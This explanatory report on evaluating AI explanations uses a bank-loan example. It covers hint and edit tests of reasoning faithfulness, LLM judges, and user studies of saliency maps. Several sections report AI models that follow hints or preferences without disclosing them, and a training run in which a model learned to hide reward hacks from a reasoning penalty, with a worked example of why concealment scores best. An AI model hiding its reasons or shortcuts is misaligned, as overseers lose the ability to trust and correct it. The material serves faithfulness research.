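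A feature attribution comes from a calculation on the model, so a tester can at least check the calculation. A language model learns to write explanations largely from text by people, who usually explain loan refusals by citing debt and savings. It can produce that explanation whatever caused its answer. Madsen and colleagues note that a model's reasoning may be plausible without being tied to the computation behind the answer. Any form of explanation can be plausible but wrong about the model, and fluent text makes this especially hard to see. Narratives can make people follow wrong advice as well as right advice, so a false one can do harm.

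### Reasoning before the answer, reasons after it

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes free-text explanations from chain-of-thought reasoning, which is step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. A language model generates each word from all the text so far, so reasoning written before the answer can change it. A justification written afterwards may still describe the cause of the answer correctly, even though it can't have changed the answer.

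However, reasoning written before an answer doesn't necessarily influence it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of models' internal activity that found "Reasoning Theater", in which models reached an answer early but kept generating reasoning.

Many current models write their reasoning in a separate section and then give an answer with a shorter explanation. The bank's auditors might read both, but the applicant would see only the answer and its explanation, so a tester should score the reasoning and the explanation separately.

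### Does the explanation credit a hint?

Nobody has a record of what really caused a language model's answer. The usual way around this is to plant a cause. A hint might be a remark about which answer somebody prefers, or a set of worked examples in which the right answer is always the first option. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question without the hint and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
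3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of their explanations credit the hint.

credit rate = switched answers that credit the hint ÷ all switched answers

Suppose the bank's model recommends approving 200 applications. The tester adds a note that the branch manager would refuse them, and 50 of the recommendations become refusals. If 20 of the 50 explanations mention the manager's view as a reason, the credit rate is 40%.

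The credit rate doesn't show how often hints change answers in the first place. A second score combines the two:

silent influence = share of answers that switch × (1 − credit rate)

Here the silent influence is 25% × 60%, or 15% of all applications. Credit rate and silent influence can rank models differently. A model that follows 50% of hints and credits 80% of the ones it follows has a silent influence of 10%. A model that follows 5% and credits 20% of those has a much worse credit rate but a lower silent influence, 4%.

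Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so some of the 50 recommendations might have changed without the note. If rerunning the questions without the note turns 10 of the 200 approvals into refusals, then roughly 10 of the 50 switches would have happened anyway, and a true explanation of those wouldn't mention the manager. The credit rate for the other 40 would be closer to 50%.

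### Does it mention an edit that mattered?

The second test replaces the hint with a small change to the input. A program inserts or alters a detail, such as adding that the applicant recently moved house, and asks the model again. If the decision changes, the detail mattered, and the new explanation should mention it:

mention rate = changed answers whose explanation mentions the edit ÷ all changed answers

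Suppose the tester makes 300 edits, 24 of them change the decision, and the explanation mentions the edit in 15 of those 24 cases. The mention rate is 15/24, or 62.5%.

A model could get 100% by listing every detail of the application in every explanation. To catch this, the tester can look at the 276 edits that made no difference. If the explanations mention 138 of them, or 50%, then:

selectivity = mention rate when the answer changed − mention rate when it didn't = 62.5 − 50 = 12.5 points

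So these explanations are only slightly more likely to mention a detail that mattered than one that didn't.

An edit can look more natural than a hint because real applications contain similar details, but it is harder to score. If the edit turns "nurse" into "freelance nurse" and the explanation refers to irregular income, a program that searches for "freelance" will count a good explanation as a failure. Most edits also leave the model's answer unchanged, so the tester may have to try hundreds to find a few dozen useful cases.

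### Can a reader predict the model's other answers?

Chen and colleagues proposed a third approach in 2023, which is to check what the explanation implies about other cases. It is a form of the counterfactual simulation that Hase and Bansal used with students, but here the aim is to test the explanation rather than the reader:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The tester writes related questions.
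3. A reader who sees only the explanation predicts the model's answer to each one, or marks it as impossible to tell.
4. The model answers the related questions, and the tester compares.

precision = correct predictions ÷ predictions made

coverage = predictions made ÷ related questions

Suppose the bank's model explains that it refused an applicant because her debt is more than half her income. The tester invents ten similar applicants. The explanation implies an answer for eight of them, so its coverage is 80%. The model gives the implied answer for six of those eight, so the explanation's precision is 75%. Precision alone isn't enough, because an explanation such as "we considered all your circumstances" implies no answers and so has a coverage of zero.

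This test needs no planted cause, and it can show when the model gives a reason that it doesn't apply to other applicants. But like other simulation tests, it needs a comparison group that predicts the model's answers without seeing the explanation. A high score also doesn't prove that the stated reason is the real one, since debt and savings may be correlated in the invented applicants.

### Results since 2023

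The hint test is the most common of the three in recent work on reasoning models. Turpin and colleagues made an early case for it in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that biased prompts distorted models' reasoning, and that the reasoning contained no acknowledgement of this. They tested models that predate the current kind, which are trained extensively to reason before answering, so it was possible that newer models would do better.

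In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested two of these reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Both models' explanations often left out hints that had influenced their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that the models acknowledged the hints as little as 25% of the time.

Work from 2026 shows that much depends on which text the tester reads. *Lie to Me* reports how often three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) acknowledged hints in each place:

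| Model | In the reasoning | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These are the extreme cases, but *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found the same pattern in 10,506 cases where 12 models had followed misleading hints. The reasoning mentioned the hint 88% of the time and the answer 33%. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in both in 32.3%, and in neither in 11.8%. The study counted words related to the hint, which can overstate how often models disclosed its influence, because a model can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason.

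The lower figure is the relevant one for the refused applicant, because her letter would usually mention only her finances, even when the manager's note affected the decision. An auditor who could read the model's reasoning could learn about the note in most of those cases.

### Hints that don't come from the user

The standard test puts the hint in the user's message, but a language model at a bank would get much of its information from other sources, such as credit files or old emails. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the hint's location matters. They wrote 100 scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added signs of what the user would like to hear. Explicit signs plainly summarized the preference, while implicit ones were raw material, such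 as Slack messages or browser history, from which the model had to infer it. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, such as the results of a search of the user's files.

Gema and colleagues also used a stricter standard, giving credit only if the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. Under this standard, a model gets no credit for noting in passing that the user is a conservative and then arguing for the conservative side as if on the merits.

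All 15 open-weight models, including recent large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, had lower credit rates when the preference came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also had a lower credit rate for implicit preferences than for explicit ones. After Gema and colleagues adjusted for clarity ratings that 11 of the models gave each text, the rate was still 13 to 14 points higher for explicit preferences, so the difficulty of reading implicit ones doesn't fully explain the gap.

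The OLMo models also show why silent influence is worth reporting. They seldom credited preferences that came from a tool, but they seldom followed them either, which left little influence unreported. The GPT-OSS models often followed preferences but rarely credited them. The same family acknowledged 93% of hints in *Lie to Me*. *Lie to Me* used different hints, but the stricter standard probably explains part of the difference.

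Across all the models, silent influence was 3 to 21 points higher for tools than for user messages. These figures may overstate the problem. Each scenario appeared with both opposing preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match the preference in half the cases. The models actually matched it in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model had taken a firm position without any preference in the prompt, but a model that already leaned one way might have just stated its own view more firmly, in which case its reasoning would be accurate without mentioning the user's preference.

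#### Asking for more openness

One possible remedy is to tell the model to say where each fact it relies on came from and how it affected the answer. Gema and colleagues found that this instruction narrowed the gap in silent influence between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent influence rose for user messages, so a bank that tracked only the gap would have mistaken this for progress.

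Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning had small and inconsistent effects. Having them reason for longer reduced silent influence in GPT-OSS-120B by 5 to 12 points but made no measurable difference in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

#### Does the reasoning help a reader notice?

Even if the reasoning doesn't record a decision to please the user, a careful reader might still spot that decision. Gema and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read each conversation and score how much the answer catered to a preference. They measured its success by how often it scored an answer that followed a preference higher than one that didn't, where guessing would give 50%.

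With the reasoning included, it succeeded 71% to 73% of the time. Removing the reasoning lowered its success rate by only 1 or 2 points when the preference was in the user's message, and had no measurable effect when the preference came from a tool. A weaker reader, GPT-4o-mini, did 2 to 3 points better with the reasoning in every condition. For this task, the reasoning added little to what a reader could work out from the question and the answer.

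### When training penalises what a model writes

A result from Google suggests that scoring explanations during training, which a developer might try if they leave things out, can make them worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's safety work on the new model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details.

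During training, a language model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. Sometimes it finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In one small training run, which wasn't part of any released model, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

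| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, even though the first measure alone suggested that the penalty was working. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it discussed openly fell only from about 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, apparently in fewer words.

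Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring program could no longer see the reasoning. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline, although the evidence is one small run and the run it was compared with.

A simple example shows why this happens. Suppose a shortcut always earns 10 points, an honest attempt earns 6 on average, and the program deducts 5 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut:

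| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 6 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 10 |

Under the penalty, honesty scores higher than an open shortcut, but a shortcut the model doesn't mention scores higher than both. Training strengthens whatever scores highest, so a model can learn to conceal shortcuts without anyone intending it. How easily it learns this may depend on how much control it has over the text of its reasoning. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shows more of this control than any other current model on a benchmark called CoTControl.

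Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Rewards could cause the same problem. If the bank trained its model to get a high credit rate, the model might learn to mention every note from a manager, whether or not the note had affected its answer. A high score on the hint test would then be little evidence that the model's explanations report what drove its answers. So a developer who wants to keep using a test of explanations should leave the test's score out of training and penalise the shortcuts themselves, for example by checking solutions with hidden tests.

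### Does leaving out the hint make an explanation false?

A common objection to hint tests is that an explanation can be true without mentioning the hint. Suppose the manager's note leads the model to recheck an applicant's savings and detect a large withdrawal it had missed. An explanation that gives the withdrawal as the reason for the refusal is accurate, though incomplete. The explanations in earlier sections are incomplete too, and a list of the top three features isn't false because it omits the fourth.

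The omission matters if the stated reasons would not have been enough without the note. The tester can check by removing the note, keeping the written reasoning, and having the model finish its answer from there. If the model still refuses the applicant, the reasoning is enough to produce the decision. If it now approves her, the note affected the decision in a way the reasoning left out. The credit rate can't distinguish these cases. Gema and colleagues state that their measure shows whether the reasoning reports a decision to use the preference, not whether the reasoning caused the answer.

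Even when the stated reasons are enough for a refusal, the applicant has grounds for complaint if the model looks for withdrawals only when a manager has suggested refusing. An explanation can be adequate for one decision and still omit why two similar applicants got different ones. An auditor comparing those decisions needs to know about the manager's hint.

Another objection is that hint tests are artificial. People seldom give a model the answer to a question, and a model can easily leave a hint out of its reasoning because it needs no written steps to follow one. But if a model can't do a long calculation without written steps, it has to write down the intermediate results and use them. That a model seldom mentions hints is therefore weak evidence that its reasoning about harder problems is unreliable. Google's training run also supports this objection. The shortcuts in that run were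 not planted, and the reasoning mentioned almost 89% of them before the penalty took effect.

Emails and browser histories make a test more realistic than a bare hint does, but models can still recognise that they are being tested. When the user's message stated preferences explicitly, 14.1% of Kimi K2.6's transcripts contained signs that it suspected a test. Gema and colleagues found that excluding such transcripts barely changed the gap between tools and user messages, but this check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

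### Language models as judges

Hundreds of thousands of explanations are too many to read by hand, so researchers usually have another language model decide whether each one credits the hint. The choice of judge can greatly change the result. In *Lie to Me*, one language model classified 69.7% of explanations as acknowledging the hint, while a combination of word searches and a different model classified 82.6% that way. The gap was 43 percentage points for hints that appealed to the tested model's tendency to agree with the user. Those hints often depend on tone, which makes it harder to decide what counts as acknowledging them.

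Gema and colleagues had two language models judge every transcript. The second judge gave all 15 models a higher credit rate than the first did, though the two ranked the models similarly (a correlation of 0.85). Credit rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same judge with the same instructions.

A judge may also be too generous to explanations that are well written. The effect on the score is easy to calculate:

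measured rate = true rate × share of real credits found + (1 − true rate) × share of false alarms

Suppose the bank's model credits hints in 40% of its explanations. The judge detects 90% of those credits and wrongly reports a credit in 20% of the other explanations, so the measured rate is 36% + 12%, or 48%. A new version of the model writes more smoothly but still credits hints 40% of the time. If the smoother text raises the judge's false-positive rate from 20% to 40%, the measured rate rises to 60%, and the bank would report a 12-point improvement when there was none.

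Narrow questions with right answers reduce this risk. For example, a judge is less likely to reward style when asked whether an explanation attributes the decision to the manager's note than when asked to rate the explanation's quality from 1 to 10. Gema and colleagues also showed one judge only the reasoning and another only the answer, so neither could use one text to fill gaps in the other.

The bank would still need people to label a sample of explanations, because two language models can agree and both be wrong. With the judge's error rates from that sample, it can correct the score:

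true rate = (measured rate − false alarms) ÷ (real credits found − false alarms)

For the new version, this gives (60 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40), which is again 40%. The bank can also test directly for a bias towards fluency by taking explanations that credit the note, deleting the sentence that does so, and polishing the rest. If a judge still counts them as crediting the note, it is responding to how well they are written.

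## Do technical scores predict what people gain?

A program can score thousands of explanations overnight, while a test with loan officers takes weeks. Choosing an explanation method by its technical score will benefit people only if a higher score leads to better understanding of the model, and better understanding leads to better decisions.

Two fairly strong links can still make a weak chain. If scores affect decisions only through understanding, and the relationships are linear, then:

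correlation of scores with decisions = correlation of scores with understanding × correlation of understanding with decisions

If both correlations on the right are 0.5, the result is 0.25, and the technical score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in decisions.

### Explanations with known errors

Researchers can rarely set the fidelity of an explanation, because they don't know exactly what the model did. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* avoided this problem by simulating both the data and the classifier. Two hundred people looked at jagged curves and predicted whether the AI would call each one A or B. Every curve had a peak (A) or a valley (B) placed at random among random bumps of about the same size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that determined the answer, but didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley.

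For three of the four groups, the researchers slid the highlight sideways so that it partly covered a stretch that didn't matter. Everyone practised on 20 curves, with feedback on the AI's answers, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap with the true cause | Average accuracy | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
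| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The researchers treated a 10-point loss in accuracy, or two more mistakes in 20, as large enough to matter. The result of lowering overlap from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, because the true effect could be anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Lowering it from 85% to 70% significantly reduced accuracy. Lowering it from 70% to 55% made little further difference, and the researchers could rule out a 10-point loss.

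They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, but the averages are weak evidence for one. At 70% overlap, people's accuracy was already within 4.4 points of guessing, so it could hardly fall further. The losses from the first two steps (6.6 and 8.1 points) would fit a steady decline just as well.

Individual scores are better evidence of a link. With fully correct highlights, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, while many of the others were close to guessing. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Worse explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who caught on, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate. An average can hide this pattern. If 45% of a group score 92% and the rest guess, the group averages 69%.

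It isn't clear why more than half of the participants did poorly even when the explanation was correct. The highlight showed them where to look, but they had to discover for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting when asked what pattern the AI used, so some may not have understood the heatmap at all. A few curves may also have been ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule, and some online participants may not have tried hard.

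Participants' own ratings wouldn't have revealed the problem. Around 40% of people in the two groups with the worst explanations agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with correct ones. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the explanations were fully correct, but mostly didn't correlate with it when the explanations contained errors.

### Comparisons of real methods

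The simulation shows that fidelity can affect what people gain from explanations. Studies of real methods offer less support for the idea that the usual technical scores identify the most helpful method.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six attribution methods on 1,150 online workers. Participants studied images with the model's predictions, and most also saw explanations. They then predicted the model's output for new images without any explanation. The researchers measured usefulness as a ratio, averaged over three rounds of training:

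usefulness = accuracy after training with explanations ÷ accuracy after training without them

| Saliency map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves of two plant families | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky model relied on background features such as snow, and Grad-CAM helped people notice this. Plain gradient maps were among the least useful for that task but among the most useful for the leaf task. No method helped with the foxes, which the model often confused.

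Scores on the deletion test didn't predict any of this. In the two tasks where explanations helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best deletion scores. The visual similarity between the highlighted regions of the two classes was a better predictor. Colin and colleagues suggest that a saliency map shows people where to look but not what to look for. Many of the people looking at curves may have had the same difficulty.

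*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reviews a study by Kares and colleagues that compared guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and LIME using questionnaires, tests of understanding and technical metrics. The three kinds of evaluation gave conflicting results about which method was best. Guided backpropagation did best on four of seven technical metrics, although it is one of the methods that failed the original randomisation test. People who saw Grad-CAM maps made the best estimates of the classifier's accuracy, but were off by 18 points on average, compared with 20 for guided backpropagation and 21 for LIME. Ratings of trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the methods.

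In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 laypeople to judge whether an AI had labelled photographs correctly. The correlation between the heatmaps' technical scores and people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. But these scores measured how well a heatmap overlapped with a box that a person had drawn around the object. This overlap measures plausibility, so the study tests whether plausibility scores predict people's accuracy and provides little evidence about whether fidelity scores do.

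People could also recognise many of the objects without help. On a varied set of photographs, they were 72.6% accurate with Grad-CAM. They were 72.1% accurate with a map from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without access to the classifier, and 76.1% accurate with three similar training images instead of a heatmap.

#### What the comparisons can't separate

Real methods differ in appearance as well as fidelity, so a more faithful method could help people less because of how its maps look. People might do better with Grad-CAM, for example, because its broad, smooth patches are easier to read than the scattered pixels of gradient maps. In their comparison, Kares and colleagues also overlaid the Grad-CAM maps on the original photograph but showed the guided backpropagation maps without it.

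Fidelity metrics also often contradict each other, so a poor correlation with deletion scores may mean that the deletion metric is flawed, not that fidelity doesn't help people. With only six methods, a correlation within one task has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so Colin and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

The simulated curves avoid these problems but leave out much of what happens in practice. A highlight that slides sideways is only one kind of error, and real methods also produce noisy or systematically biased explanations. Nobody knows what deletion score would correspond to 70% overlap. All four groups saw highlights, so the experiment can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none. The simulated AI was also always right, so an explanation that was correct about the model was also correct about the task. If a bank's model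 has learned a bad rule, a truthful explanation of it would conflict with what loan officers know.

Together, the two kinds of evidence give the bank good reason to avoid explanations that badly misdescribe its model, but little reason to think a method scoring 0.92 will help people more than one scoring 0.90.

### From understanding to decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested the link between predicting a model's output and using the model well. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would classify a plate of food as above a certain percentage of fat. In another, 102 people classified plates themselves, most with the AI's help. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations showed either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

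| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Judging the food** | | |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

Accuracy on the prediction task did not differ between the explanations, even on questions where the AI had misread the food. But when people made their own decisions, they caught many more of the AI's mistakes if they saw similar plates rather than ingredients. People's preferences didn't reliably show which explanation helped more either. Those who predicted the AI's answers preferred the similar plates, while those who judged the food themselves preferred the ingredients, even though ingredients made them more likely to accept bad advice.

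Buçinca and colleagues think that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed because people predicting the AI could see the true fat content. The experiments compared only two explanations, so they show that a prediction test can miss an important difference, but not how often this happens. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

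The researchers also watched 11 people judge the food while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations than they otherwise would. A bank that interviews its officers as they work could overestimate their usual attention to explanations for the same reason.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, also found that the maps helped people less often when they made decisions about the image than when they answered questions about the AI.

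*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* presents a score trained on human judgements to predict which explanations people will prefer. It could replace some preference surveys, but it wouldn't measure how much an explanation helps people, since the people judging food preferred the explanation that helped them catch fewer mistakes.

### An order for testing

If no cheap test can stand in for an expensive one, the bank can still use the cheap ones to rule things out. Technical tests can reject explanations that misdescribe the model. Human-level tests can then reject those that nobody can use, and application-level tests can check whether the remaining ones deliver the claimed benefit. Here is how the bank might test a SHAP chart for its loan officers, after checking that reruns agree:

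| Level | Measure | Comparison | The chart fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | How often it names the right main feature on a model with known contributions, and its deletion score on the bank's own model | A random ranking of features | It names the wrong main feature for more than 5% of applicants, or does no better than random at deletion |
| Human | How often laypeople can tell which of two new applicants the model will score lower | People who studied the same cases and scores without charts | Even the top of the 95% interval for the gain is below 5 points |
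| Application | Loan officers' correct decisions on past loans with known outcomes, with the model wrong at a realistic rate | Officers who see only the model's prediction | The 95% interval for the gain includes zero or a loss |

The cut-offs are examples, and the bank should set its own before it sees any results. It should not use technical scores to choose among the methods that pass, since it might discard the one that people find most useful. Human-level tests can be cheap enough to run on several methods. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50.

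The charts can pass the test with laypeople if a large enough benefit is still possible, but in the final test, with officers, they have to show a benefit. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for the gain is about 2.9 points. If laypeople gain 1 point from the charts, the true gain is probably no more than 3.9, and the bank can stop testing. If they gain 3 points, the true gain could be as high as 5.9, so the bank should test the charts with officers. The bank should also look at individual scores, in case the charts work very well for a minority.

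An explanation can fail a prediction test and still be useful, though. The interval counterfactuals that Röber and colleagues tested improved people's estimates of house prices without helping them predict the model's output. If the bank's explanation links each reason to an entry in the credit file, its purpose is to help officers find outdated entries. The human-level test should then count the planted errors people find with the explanation and compare that with the number found by people who have only the file.

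A failure at this level may also come from the chart rather than from SHAP. Sokol and Vogt (2024) propose separately validating the technical building blocks, what the user sees and how the system communicates. Before giving up on SHAP, the bank could put the same attributions into a simpler chart and repeat the test.

#### The medical-imaging framework

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar order for medical imaging. The researchers, who work at the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, would test consistency, then plausibility, then fidelity, and only then ask clinicians whether the explanation helps them work better or faster. They also want to avoid wasting experts' time on poor explanations. They leave developers to justify the pass marks for each application, and they include no test on laypeople before the clinicians.

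The main difference is that an explanation has to pass a plausibility test before anyone checks its fidelity. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the image background. A heatmap that correctly highlighted this information would score low on plausibility. Because plausibility is tested first, the heatmap could fail before anyone checked its fidelity, and the hospital might discard the explanation that exposed the flaw.

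Their demonstration doesn't show whether this matters in practice. They compared two kinds of heatmap on simulated mammograms, and one did better on both plausibility and fidelity. They didn't run the final test with clinicians.

Plausibility is still worth measuring, because an odd explanation can alert people to a problem. If the bank's charts showed higher income counting against applicants, the bank should first test the charts' fidelity. If the charts passed, it should then examine the model.
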